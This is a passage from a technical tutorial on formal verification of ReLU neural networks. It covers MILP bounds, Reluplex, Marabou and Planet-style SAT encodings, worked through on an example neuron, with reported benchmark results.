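y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·d,  y ≤ z − l(1 − d),  d = 0 or 1.

Setting d = 1 makes the neuron active, and d = 0 makes it inactive. Minimising and maximising z for a later neuron gives the true range of z. For neuron b, the solver finds that the minimum and maximum are both 0.25.

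*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) states that the number of unfixed binary variables equals the number of unstable neurons, those whose phase is still undecided. Each time an easily computed bound settles a neuron's phase, it therefore removes one of these variables.

Tight bounds also help with the neurons that stay undecided. When the solver first allows fractional values of d, the constraint y ≤ u·d requires d ≥ y/u, and putting the smallest permitted d into the other upper limit gives

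y ≤ z − l + l·y/u, which rearranges to y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The solver starts from Ehlers's triangle relaxation, so it has less left to search if the triangles are small. For example, if a neuron's input z has bounds l = −0.1 and u = 1, the triangle allows an output of up to about 0.09 at z = 0. If we replace these bounds with −M and M, where M = 1, the limit rises to 0.5.

When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate bounds with a single M for each neuron, the average time per image on the same MNIST classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

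Tjeng and colleagues tested a classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, the bounds left an average of only 121 undecided for the search to consider. A second network with the same architecture but different training had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. These bounds fix a ReLU's phase only for inputs near one image. When they instead computed bounds over all valid images, and only afterwards restricted the input to the neighbourhood of one image, the average search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

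*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) observes that as the input region grows, linear relaxations become looser and the number of unstable neurons grows rapidly. This is a problem for shrinking a network, because a replacement has to be correct on the whole domain.

### What a timed-out run still proves

An optimisation that times out still gives a bound, whereas a yes-or-no query that times out gives nothing. Suppose a MILP solver is maximising z. At any point in the search, it has a linear-programming upper bound on z for each unexplored branch, as well as the value of z at the best input found so far. The largest of these numbers is an upper bound on the true maximum, and it never rises as the search continues. Tjeng and colleagues point this out to correct an earlier claim that stopping early gives nothing useful.

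Suppose the solver stops with an upper bound of −0.1 on z, and the best input it has found gives z = −0.8. The true maximum lies between these values, so the neuron is always inactive. If the upper bound is 0.3 instead, the phase remains undecided. That bound is still worth keeping if the linear relaxation gave 1.2, because it makes this neuron's triangle smaller and may settle the phase of a neuron in a later layer.

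The −0.8 is only the largest value the solver has found, not an upper bound. A positive value would have settled the query by showing that the neuron can be active.

### Simulation

Running the network on chosen or random inputs can show that a neuron is variable, but no number of tests can prove that it is fixed. The smallest and largest values of z in the tests form an interval inside the true range, so the neuron is variable if that interval has values on both sides of zero. Sound bounds enclose the true range, so they prove the neuron is fixed when both lie on the same side of zero.

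Two tests are enough to show that neuron c changes phase. Its pre-activation is −0.5 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, so no sharper bound or longer search could prove that it stays in one phase. Every test of neuron b gives 0.25, but even a million tests would show only that it may stay in one phase.

Serra and colleagues measured how reliable such candidates are. They ran the training images through their classifiers and listed every neuron that never changed phase. The lists covered 32% of neurons on MNIST, 41% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. On the test images, about 1% of the listed neurons did change phase. That error rate is low for approximate compression, but the test does not prove that the other listed neurons never change phase, because the test images are also only a sample of the domain.

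### One optimisation for all the neurons

The 2021 method of Serra and colleagues combines simulation with the exact encoding to search for inputs that put neurons in phases not yet seen. For each neuron that no known input activates, the program adds a variable p ≤ d. For each neuron that no known input deactivates, it adds a variable q ≤ 1 − d. The solver maximises the sum of all the p's and q's.

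In the example network, setting x = 1 makes h₁, h₃, a, b and c active and h₂ inactive. At x = −1, h₁, h₂ and h₃ swap phases and c becomes inactive. These two inputs show both phases of every neuron except a and b, which are active at both. The solver then maximises q for a and b and gets zero, which proves in a single step that both are always active.

The method also runs the real network on the input from each solution to the linear relaxation. The solution's ReLU values may be wrong, but the run gives a true set of phases, which may include some not yet observed. The earlier pass over the training images also saves time, with a median speedup of 3.2 times on the smallest MNIST networks.

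On MNIST networks with two layers of 100 neurons, the combined program was a median of 77 times faster than solving a separate problem for each neuron, and with two layers of 400 it was 193 times faster. Serra and colleagues increased the network size until most MNIST runs exceeded three hours. They reached five layers of 100 neurons and two layers of 800, and say the method isn't applicable to very large networks.

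Networks trained without a penalty on the size of their weights had almost no removable neurons. With a penalty small enough to leave accuracy unchanged, about 20% of the neurons in the larger MNIST networks were removable.

Combining the neurons can leave all of them unsettled if time runs out. Suppose ten candidates remain and the solver has shown that the sum is at most 3. Then no single input reveals more than three of the missing phases, but different inputs could reveal different ones, so all ten neurons may still be variable. A separate run for each neuron might have settled some of them.

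### Tighter bounds since 2021

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses fewer than one binary variable per undecided neuron, because each optimisation pushes each neuron's output in only one direction. To find the smallest value of neuron b, we minimise 0.25 + h₁ − h₃. This pushes h₁ down until it meets y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever sets the higher limit. That limit is exactly the ReLU's output, so h₁ needs no binary variable. Minimising also pushes h₃ up, into the part of its triangle above the ReLU's output, so h₃ does need one. For the largest value of neuron b, the roles are reversed. Each optimisation needs one binary variable instead of two, and both give 0.25.

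This saving applies to the last layer of ReLUs before the neuron, where it halves the number of binary variables over the two optimisations together. Xu and colleagues argue that no complete encoding can save any more in the earlier layers unless P = NP. That can only be true of networks in general. For example, if no weight after the first layer is negative, minimising pushes every ReLU's output down, so a single linear program gives the exact minimum at any depth.

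Their verifier, LayerABS, treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last, and passes the improved bounds forward. It first tries linear bounds alone, then encodes the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if both attempts fail. They tested it on whether small changes to an image could change its label, with 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the timeouts were:

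| Verifier | Timeouts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| LayerABS | 25 |
| LayerABS with the ordinary encoding | 26 |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 41 |
| MIPVerify | 47 |
| Marabou | 60 |

In the second row, LayerABS keeps nearly all of its advantage over MIPVerify without the new encoding, so the advantage must come mainly from the way it builds up its bounds. The encoding still cut the average time by 7% to 27% on the six MNIST networks, counting only problems that needed a MILP solver and finished within the time limit.

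*Clip-and-Verify* takes a different approach and extends the centre-and-radius formula to a box with linear constraints. Suppose the permitted inputs must also satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0,

z ≥ z + β(g·x + h),

because the added term is never positive. If z is a linear function of the input, or has one as a lower bound, the right-hand side is linear too, and the formula gives its minimum over the box. Every β gives a sound bound, and the best β gives the exact minimum of the linear function under the constraint. Finding it takes little more than sorting a list with one entry per input. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

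For example, suppose a neuron has pre-activation z = u + v + 1.5, with u and v between −1 and 1. The box alone gives a minimum of −0.5. The constraint u + v ≥ −1 can be written as −u − v − 1 ≤ 0. Adding its left side to z with multiplier β = 1 cancels u and v and gives a lower bound of 0.5, so the neuron is always active.

If the constraint is part of the domain, like the limit on the sum of the pixels, the neuron stays in one phase on all of D. *Clip-and-Verify*, however, takes its constraints from case splits and from the region where the property remains unproved, so the phases it finds are proved only where those constraints hold.

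The calculation runs well on a graphics processor. One round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten steps per problem. The average error was below 0.001 for both. On ACAS Xu, the tighter bounds reduced the number of subproblems in the search from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On a benchmark of neural-network controllers, the number of subproblems fell by 96%.

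Better bounds don't always reduce the total running time, though. On a third benchmark, nn4sys, the same method halved the number of subproblems but took 2,846 seconds instead of 1,581. Using the constraints only to shrink the input box takes less computation. This version left more subproblems but finished in 1,194 seconds.

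## How Reluplex answers the query

Neuron b's pre-activation is always 0.25, but the linear relaxation could only bound it between −0.25 and 0.75. To prove that b is always active, a solver has to reason about the phases of h₁ and h₃, the two ReLUs that feed it.

The most direct way is to write each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases and hand the result to a general-purpose SMT solver. For a ReLU with pre-activation z and output y, the choice is

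(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

In the worst case, the solver's SAT engine must check all 2ⁿ combinations of cases for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues report that this also happens in practice, so the encoding works only for very small networks. Before Reluplex, even dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Neuron b has only four combinations of phases to consider, but a whole ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰, and many of the 300 phases don't affect a given query. Reluplex delays choosing a phase until there is some evidence that the choice matters.

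### Pairs that may disagree

Katz and colleagues added a predicate to the theory of linear arithmetic, ReLU(z, y), which is true exactly when y = max(0, z). A network and a linear property can then be written as a list of constraints that must all hold, with no disjunctions for the SAT engine to enumerate.

Reluplex represents each neuron with two variables. The backward-facing variable, z, is the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the forward-facing variable, y, is the value passed to the next layer. During the search, z and y may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, y = max(0, z). The solver first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then looks for pairs that violate the ReLU relation and repairs them one at a time.

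The linear part is the simplex algorithm. It stores a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for every variable, along with a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable (a basic variable) in terms of others (the non-basic variables). The equation z = x, for example, enters the tableau as a = z − x, where a is an extra variable whose bounds are both 0. All values start at zero, and two operations change the state:

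- An update changes the value of one non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones, so the equations still hold.
- A pivot solves an equation for a different variable, so that a basic and a non-basic variable swap roles. No values change.

The solver can directly update only non-basic variables. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver searches its equation for a non-basic variable that can move in the right direction within its own bounds. It pivots the two, then updates the out-of-bounds variable, which is now non-basic. If no non-basic variable in the equation can move that way, the linear constraints have no solution.

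Reluplex adds rules to simplex for repairing pairs that violate y = max(0, z). It can set z to y, provided that y isn't negative, or set y to max(0, z). The variable that changes must be non-basic, so Reluplex may have to pivot first. A repair can push other variables out of bounds, and ordinary simplex steps then bring them back.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the absolute-value network, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1:

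| Step | x | z₁ | y₁ | z₂ | y₂ | Output | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | output too low |
| Raise the output; y₁ follows | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | first pair broken |
| Raise z₁; x and z₂ follow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5. The solver never had to choose a phase for either neuron.

### The query for neuron b

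Reluplex can answer a segment-membership query without modification, because it already represents a neuron's pre-activation as a variable with its own bounds. To prove that neuron b is always active, we set the upper bound of this backward-facing variable to 0 and check that no solution exists.

Basic simplex has no strict inequalities, so the query is b ≤ 0 rather than b < 0. UNSAT then proves slightly more than we need, namely that b is always positive. (A neuron whose minimum is exactly 0 would fail this test, even though it never leaves the active segment.)

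We can leave out h₂, which doesn't feed b. The constraints are

z₁ = x,  z₃ = x,  b = 0.25 + y₁ − y₃,  −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,  b ≤ 0,

together with ReLU(z₁, y₁) and ReLU(z₃, y₃). One possible run begins like this, with each row showing the values once the linear constraints hold again:

| Repair | x | z₁ | y₁ | z₃ | y₃ | b | Broken pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | h₃ |
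| Set z₃ to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | h₁ |
| Set y₁ to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | h₃ |
| Set z₃ to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | h₁ |
| Set y₁ to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | h₃ |

Repairing either pair breaks the other, because the query requires y₃ to be at least 0.25 larger than y₁, but the two neurons receive the same input and should give the same output. Each round raises x by 0.25, until the fifth repair of h₃ would push x above its upper limit of 1.

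Repairs are good at finding solutions but can't show that none exists. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on a pair when the count reaches a limit. Katz and colleagues chose a limit of five by experiment. A split creates two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and the neuron active, the other with z ≤ 0 and the neuron inactive.

In this run h₃ reaches the limit first, but the two neurons are interchangeable and a split on h₁ is just as good:

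- If h₁ is active, then x ≥ 0. Since z₃ = x, the lower bound of z₃ rises to 0 and h₃ must be active too. Both outputs equal x, so b = 0.25 + x − x = 0.25.
- If h₁ is inactive, then x ≤ 0. The upper bound of z₃ falls to 0, so h₃ is inactive as well. Both outputs are 0, and again b = 0.25.

Both cases contradict b ≤ 0, so the query is UNSAT and neuron b is always active. One split was enough because the bounds on x in each case determined the phase of h₃.

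### Deriving bounds during the search

Reluplex gets such bounds from the tableau. Each row expresses a basic variable as a weighted sum of non-basic ones, so interval arithmetic on the row gives lower and upper bounds for that variable. If either bound is tighter than the stored one, the solver keeps it and may use it to tighten others. Pivoting rewrites the rows, which can yield bounds that interval arithmetic on the original equations didn't.

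Once the bounds settle a neuron's phase, the solver doesn't have to split on it. A positive lower bound on y is enough to show that the neuron is active. Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly because of the computation required, but Katz and colleagues found that tightening them more often was worthwhile. After their program had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound derivation often eliminated all the rest.

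Neuron b can in fact do without its split. After the first pivot in the run above, the tableau contains a row equivalent to

y₃ = 0.25 + y₁ − b.

Since y₁ ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, this gives y₃ ≥ 0.25, so h₃ must be active. Then x = z₃ = y₃ ≥ 0.25, which makes h₁ active too. When both are active, b = 0.25. This contradicts b ≤ 0, so no case split is needed.

The relaxation in the previous section missed this because it bounded b without assuming anything about it. Here the solver can use the query itself as a constraint. (The phases it derives for h₁ and h₃ therefore hold only under that constraint.)

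Bound derivation also detects when the current set of splits is impossible. If some variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the solver must backtrack, and it can often undo more than the latest split. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Changing the sixth, seventh or eighth can't remove the contradiction, so the solver discards all three at once. Otherwise it might find the same contradiction again in up to eight combinations of those phases.

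Katz and colleagues describe another shortcut, which needs more care in a phase proof. If the lower bound on z is slightly below zero, say −0.001, the solver can round it up to 0 and treat the neuron as active. This removes a ReLU but also excludes some legitimate inputs. SAT answers remain valid because any solution to the smaller problem also solves the original one. However, an UNSAT answer no longer proves that the phase is fixed, because the excluded inputs might include one that changes it.

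### The 2017 experiments

The first implementation combined a modified version of GLPK, an open-source linear-programming solver, with code for the ReLU rules and a small SMT core to manage the splits. Katz and colleagues first compared it with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver that they ran on the mixed-integer encoding. They chose two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each to check whether a given output could reach some constant. Each query had a four-hour time limit.

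| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting and timed out otherwise. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex.

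The comparison is weaker evidence for phase proofs than it appears from the table. All eight queries were satisfiable, so it tested how fast the solvers found a satisfying input, whereas a phase proof needs an UNSAT answer. Gurobi was also at a disadvantage because its encoding used one very large constant M for every ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues later found that loose constants can make a MILP solver more than a thousand times slower.

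The ten ACAS Xu properties are a better guide, since most of them turned out to be UNSAT. The averages below come from dividing the published totals by the number of networks:

| Property | Networks proved | Average time | Average number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow intruder; "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 41 | 2.7 hours | 37,000 |
| 3: intruder ahead and approaching; never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 11 minutes | 1,200 |
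| 4: intruder ahead, moving away more slowly; never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 5 minutes | 570 |
| 6: intruder far away; always "clear of conflict" | 1 | 50 hours | 548,000 |
| 9: intruder nearby; always "strong left" | 1 | 28 hours | 227,000 |

These searches were long but covered only a tiny part of the possible tree. For property 1, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47. A full binary tree of that depth has about 10¹⁴ leaves, but the solver made only around 37,000 splits per network.

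Reluplex also found violations. On property 8, it took 11 hours to find an input where the network's advice contradicted the original lookup table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of its 36 networks, which are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, though Katz and colleagues later judged that behaviour acceptable.

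Running time depended heavily on the size of the input domain. In a separate test on one network, Katz and colleagues asked whether the advice could change if every input moved by at most δ from a chosen point. For three of the five points they chose, the answer was UNSAT at every δ. These are the times for the slowest of the three:

| δ | Time to prove UNSAT |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
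| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

Making δ ten times larger made the proof take about 2,400 times as long at this input point, and roughly 900 and 1,200 times as long at the other two. In a wider domain, the bounds alone fix fewer phases, so the solver has to split more. This makes phase proofs harder, because they have to cover the whole domain. Katz and colleagues also attribute the timeout on property 7 partly to its large domain.

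### Marabou

In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, so that many processors can work on one query at the same time. Each subproblem has a time limit. If Marabou doesn't solve a subproblem within that limit, it divides the subproblem into smaller ones and gives each of them more time. The original query is UNSAT once every remaining subproblem is UNSAT.

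There are two ways to divide a subproblem. Marabou can cut the range of one input, which works well for ACAS Xu with its five inputs but poorly for images with hundreds of pixels, where narrowing one pixel fixes few phases. Or it can split on a ReLU. To choose one, the 2020 method calculates each undecided neuron's polarity from its bounds l and u:

p = (l + u)/(u − l).

A neuron with bounds −1 and 1 has polarity 0, and one with bounds −0.1 and 1 has polarity of about 0.82. Splitting on the second neuron would probably give one easy subproblem and one nearly as hard as the original. The method therefore prefers polarities near zero, and neurons in early layers, whose phases affect more of the network. (The same paper gives the repair limit in the original Reluplex as 20 instead of five, and notes that splitting even sooner sometimes helps.)

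By version 2.0, in 2024, Marabou had replaced the Reluplex procedure as its default. Wu and colleagues describe the replacement, DeepSoI, which adds up the violations of all the ReLU pairs and tries to reduce the total to zero. Repairing one pair by breaking another, as in the run for neuron b, therefore makes no progress. For that query the total can never fall below 0.25, because y₃ must exceed y₁ by at least that much, although the two should be equal. DeepSoI provably converges to a solution if one exists. If it doesn't find one, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the most influence on the total.

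Marabou 2.0 reduces the computation needed for a split by introducing an extra variable for each ReLU at the start, equal to y − z and never negative. Setting this variable's upper bound to 0 makes the neuron active, while setting the upper bound of y to 0 makes the neuron inactive. A split then changes only bounds and adds no equations, so the solver doesn't have to rebuild the tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the simplex engine's running time.

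Marabou 2.0 also relies more on bounds than Reluplex did. It can compute them in seven ways, including interval arithmetic, linear programming and MILP. By default it uses CROWN-style linear bound propagation, which it repeats at every new state of the search. Many phase queries should therefore need little or no splitting.

The first version of Marabou supported only ReLU and maximum functions. The search procedure in version 2.0 also handles absolute value, sign, leaky ReLU, rounding and clipping, so it can answer the query for the clipped linear unit with three segments. Version 2.0 can't yet produce a certificate for clipping or rounding, but it can for ReLUs, and that certificate records the whole tree of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper that uses this version of Marabou, points out that the tree may grow exponentially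 with the number of neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604MB to 57MB. Some of the clearest gains were on UNSAT queries. For one robot-navigation network, the early version timed out on five queries that version 2.0 proved UNSAT in 6 to 14 minutes each. A few queries took longer, including a satisfiable one from the same application that went from 17 to 71 seconds.

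Marabou is no longer the fastest verifier. In the 2023 competition it solved 594 problems, the most of any tool that ran without a graphics processor, but α-β-CROWN solved 721 using one. Wu and colleagues say the gap is widest on larger networks. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), tools based on bound propagation have won every recent competition. Researchers still build on Reluplex, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks.

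## How Planet-style encodings answer the query

Planet, the solver that Ehlers published in the same year as Reluplex, chooses phases from the start, whereas Reluplex delays choosing them for as long as it can. In Planet, a SAT solver chooses the phases and records which combinations have failed, while linear programming quickly detects choices that can't work.

### Phases as Boolean variables

Planet gives each ReLU two Boolean variables, one for the active phase and one for the inactive phase, and adds clauses that make exactly one of them true. It also supports max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. Each max-pooling node gets one variable per input, and the true variable marks the input that the node outputs.

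The SAT solver knows nothing about weights. The arithmetic sits in a separate linear program that covers the whole network, with the triangle relaxation in place of each undecided ReLU. When the SAT solver chooses a phase, Planet adds constraints to this program:

- Inactive: y = 0 and z ≤ 0.
- Active: y ≤ z.

Adding y ≤ z is enough to fix a neuron to the active phase, because the triangle already includes y ≥ z and y ≥ 0. Together, the three inequalities give y = z and z ≥ 0. Once every neuron is fixed to a phase, the program describes the network exactly.

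Ehlers's paper prints the active constraint reversed, as y ≥ z. This must be a slip, since the relaxation already includes that inequality. Implementing it as printed would give wrong SAT answers. For neuron b, whose pre-activation is 0.25 + h₁ − h₃, the case with h₁ and h₃ both active would still allow x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₃ = 0.5. That gives b = −0.25, so the solver would report that b can be inactive. UNSAT answers would still be correct, because the mistake only lets in extra points.

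### Before the first choice

Planet first tightens every node's bounds with linear programs, repeating this until a round changes the bounds by less than 1.0 in total. On very large networks, it stops once it has made 5,000 updates and updated every node at least three times.

Planet includes the property in these programs, and for neuron b this makes all the difference. Without the property, repeating the linear programs didn't help. Now add the query b ≤ 0, which requires h₃ to exceed h₁ by at least 0.25:

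| Round | Range of x used for the triangles | Range of x that the linear programs find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | exactly 0 |
| 3 | exactly 0 | no solution |

In the first round, the triangles are tall enough to allow a gap of 0.25 only when x is near the middle of its range. This narrower range gives shorter triangles, which allow the gap only at x = 0. But both ReLUs output 0 there, so there is no gap. The query is therefore UNSAT, and Planet has proved that b is always active without choosing a phase for any ReLU.

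### Conflicts and short clauses

Most queries on real networks don't end so early. To show the search on the same example, suppose Planet had kept its first set of triangles and the network still contained h₂, which doesn't feed b.

Suppose the SAT solver makes h₂ and then h₃ inactive. The linear program is now infeasible, because h₃ = 0 means that b is at least 0.25. Planet must add a conflict clause so that the SAT solver never tries this combination again. The clause "h₂ is active or h₃ is active" is correct but weaker than it could be, because h₂ did not contribute to the conflict.

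Ehlers shortens such clauses with elastic filtering, an older technique for finding the cause of an infeasible linear program:

1. Give each chosen phase a slack variable, the amount by which its constraints may fail. Here h₂ ≤ s₂ and −x ≤ s₂, while h₃ ≤ s₃ and x ≤ s₃.
2. Minimise a weighted sum of the slacks. With equal weights the answer is s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 0.25, so only h₃ is to blame.
3. Set the largest slack to zero, which enforces that phase strictly, and solve again.
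4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program is infeasible. The phases now enforced strictly are enough to cause the conflict.

In the example, enforcing h₃'s phase immediately makes the program infeasible, so the new clause only requires h₃ to be active. Of the three neurons' eight phase combinations, the longer clause rules out two and the shorter one rules out four. In general, a clause that mentions k of n ReLUs rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations, so removing a phase from the clause doubles the number it rules out. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* gives the intuition for step 3, that fixing the most violated constraints first leads to a conflict sooner. Shortening clauses this way means solving several more linear programs for every conflict.

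### Phases that follow from other phases

Planet adds a numerical version of unit propagation, which passes lower and upper bounds through the network to find phases that the current choices imply.

Ehlers's example has two ReLUs feeding a max-pooling node. The first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second's between 0.1 and 2. The second is always active, since its output never falls to zero. If the solver makes the first inactive, its output is 0, so the pooling node must take its value from the second. Bounds on the pooling node can also help determine the phases of the ReLUs that feed it. Suppose we know only that the pooling node's value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If the first ReLU is inactive, the second must be active, because nothing else could supply a positive value.

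This takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program. So Planet does it after every choice, and runs the linear program only when it can't deduce any more phases. In the example with neuron b, the clause that h₃ is active means x can't be negative, so h₁ must be active too. The linear program then finds b = 0.25, which contradicts the query. Planet has no choices left to undo, so it answers UNSAT.

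Planet also gets useful information when the linear program is feasible. Any solution proves feasibility, so Planet can look for one that helps later in the search. It minimizes the total output of the undecided ReLUs and, with a lower weight, the max-pooling nodes. Small outputs tend to lie on the true ReLU graph instead of inside the triangle. Planet records the phases of the neurons whose values lie on the graph, and doesn't need to run the linear program again if the SAT solver later picks those phases.

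In a network without max-pooling, if the smallest possible sum of the undecided neurons' outputs is above zero, those neurons can't all be inactive, since their outputs would then add up to zero. This gives a new clause requiring at least one of them to be active. For neuron b, before any choices, the minimum of h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is 0.25, so at least one of the three must be active.

### Posing the segment-membership query

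Planet's linear program has one variable per node. For a ReLU node, that variable is the output, so the pre-activation z has no variable. To query z, we truncate the network at the neuron and make that last node linear, so that its output is z. The property is then one inequality on the output, either z ≤ 0 to prove that the neuron is always active or z ≥ 0 to prove that it is always inactive.

A segment with two finite ends needs an "or", which must become an extra output. The distance formula with two additional ReLUs would work, but since Planet supports maxima there is a neater way:

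t = max(sᵢ − z, z − sᵢ₊₁), with the property t ≥ 0.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) builds disjunctions from max-pooling units in the same way. For the clipped linear unit with breakpoints −1 and 1 and a pre-activation between −0.8 and 0.8, t never rises above −0.2, so the query is UNSAT and the unit always stays in its middle segment. If u can go up to 2, z reaches 1.3 and t reaches 0.3, so the query is SAT. The two sides of the segment are the two phases of one pooling node, and the SAT solver can choose between them as it does with any other phases.

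Some neurons don't need their own query. If we run Planet's first stage with the input domain and no property, every phase it infers before its first choice holds for all inputs in the domain, which proves that the neuron is fixed. In the example network, this stage settles neuron a, but settling neuron b takes a separate query. It makes sense to run the first stage once for the whole network and then query only the neurons it leaves undecided.

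### What the 2017 experiments found

Ehlers first tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The network has six inputs, a layer of 40 linear nodes, a layer of max-pooling nodes and 21 ReLUs. For each of 100 cases, he searched for how far the inputs could change without ever altering the prediction. This took five queries per case, or 500 in all, each with a one-hour limit.

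He compared Planet with the SMT solver Yices and with Gurobi. Yices and Gurobi both took too long to be practical when given only the plain encoding. He then added the constraints from Planet's relaxation to their input and included the time needed to compute them in the running times. Yices became practical, though still slower than Planet, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries.

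So the relaxation mattered more than the solver. The result is weaker evidence about conflict clauses and implied phases, since the commercial solver Gurobi did just as well without Planet's versions of them. Ehlers points out that Gurobi is highly optimised, while Planet spends most of its time in a slower open-source linear-programming library. Yices was also at a disadvantage because it uses exact arithmetic.

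The second test used a simplified digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, including 18 ReLUs and 48 max-pooling nodes with 16 inputs each. These have 2²¹⁰ possible phase combinations. The paper gives 2¹⁶², which doesn't match its own formula.

| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Can some image score as a "2" by a margin of 20? | SAT | 4 minutes |
| By a margin of 30? | SAT | 33 minutes |
| By a margin of 35? | none | timed out at 4 hours |
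| By a margin of 50? | UNSAT | 5 minutes |
| Can changing pixels by up to 8% turn a given "3" into a "4"? | UNSAT | 2 minutes |
| By up to 12%? | none | timed out at 4 hours |
| By any amount, if the changes to neighbouring pixels differ by at most 5%? | UNSAT | 9 minutes |

In the first four rows, questions are hardest near the point where the answer switches from SAT to UNSAT. Bunel and colleagues found the same for every solver they tried when they varied the margin on networks built for the purpose. For a phase query, the margin is the distance between zero and the nearest value the pre-activation can take. A neuron that never rises above −5 should be much easier to prove inactive than a similar one that reaches −0.001.

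Planet could not practically verify the unsimplified digit classifier, because solving the linear program for one bound on one node took more than 30 minutes, and Planet has to solve two for every node before it starts to search.

### Planet and Reluplex compared

Both solvers split on phases, and both use conflicts to skip combinations that can't work. They differ in most other respects:

| | Reluplex | Planet |
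|---|---|---|
| Main record of what it has learned | bounds and equations in the simplex tableau | clauses about phases |
| When it chooses a phase | after repeated repairs to one neuron fail | whenever no more phases follow from earlier ones |
| Upper limit on an undecided ReLU's output | y ≤ u | the sloping edge of the triangle |
| When it can answer SAT | as soon as every pair agrees | only when every neuron has a phase |
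| Activation functions | ReLU | ReLU and max-pooling |

The third row affects how much each solver can prove without splitting. With y ≤ u as the only upper bound on y, the relaxation does no better than interval arithmetic on neurons a and b, whereas the triangle relaxation fixes the phase of a. Reluplex partly makes up for this by deriving bounds as it pivots.

Katz and colleagues extended simplex specifically for ReLUs, so a network with max-pooling first has to be rewritten with ReLUs. This is always possible because max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q), but a pooling node with 16 inputs becomes 15 ReLUs.

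Bunel and colleagues compared Planet and Reluplex. Both were extremely fast on Ehlers's 500 collision queries. On 188 queries about the deeper ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex solved 79% within two hours, more than Planet or any other existing method in the test.

This is probably because Planet builds its relaxation only once, at the start. Choosing a phase adds constraints for that neuron, but the triangles for all the others stay the same size. Bunel and colleagues wrote a solver that also split on phases and used the same triangles, but recalculated every bound after each split. It took an average of 1.69 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but still solved significantly more queries. Their best method split the input ranges instead and solved 98% of the queries within one hour.

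### NeuralSAT

Six years after Planet, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) returned to Planet's division of labour with improved components in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. DPLL(T) is the standard name for the loop in which an SMT solver alternates between Boolean choices and arithmetic checks. They argue that Planet and Reluplex both lost the benefits of clause learning by moving the choice of phase into the arithmetic. This claim is hard to reconcile with Planet's design, which has a Boolean variable for every phase and learns a clause from every conflict.

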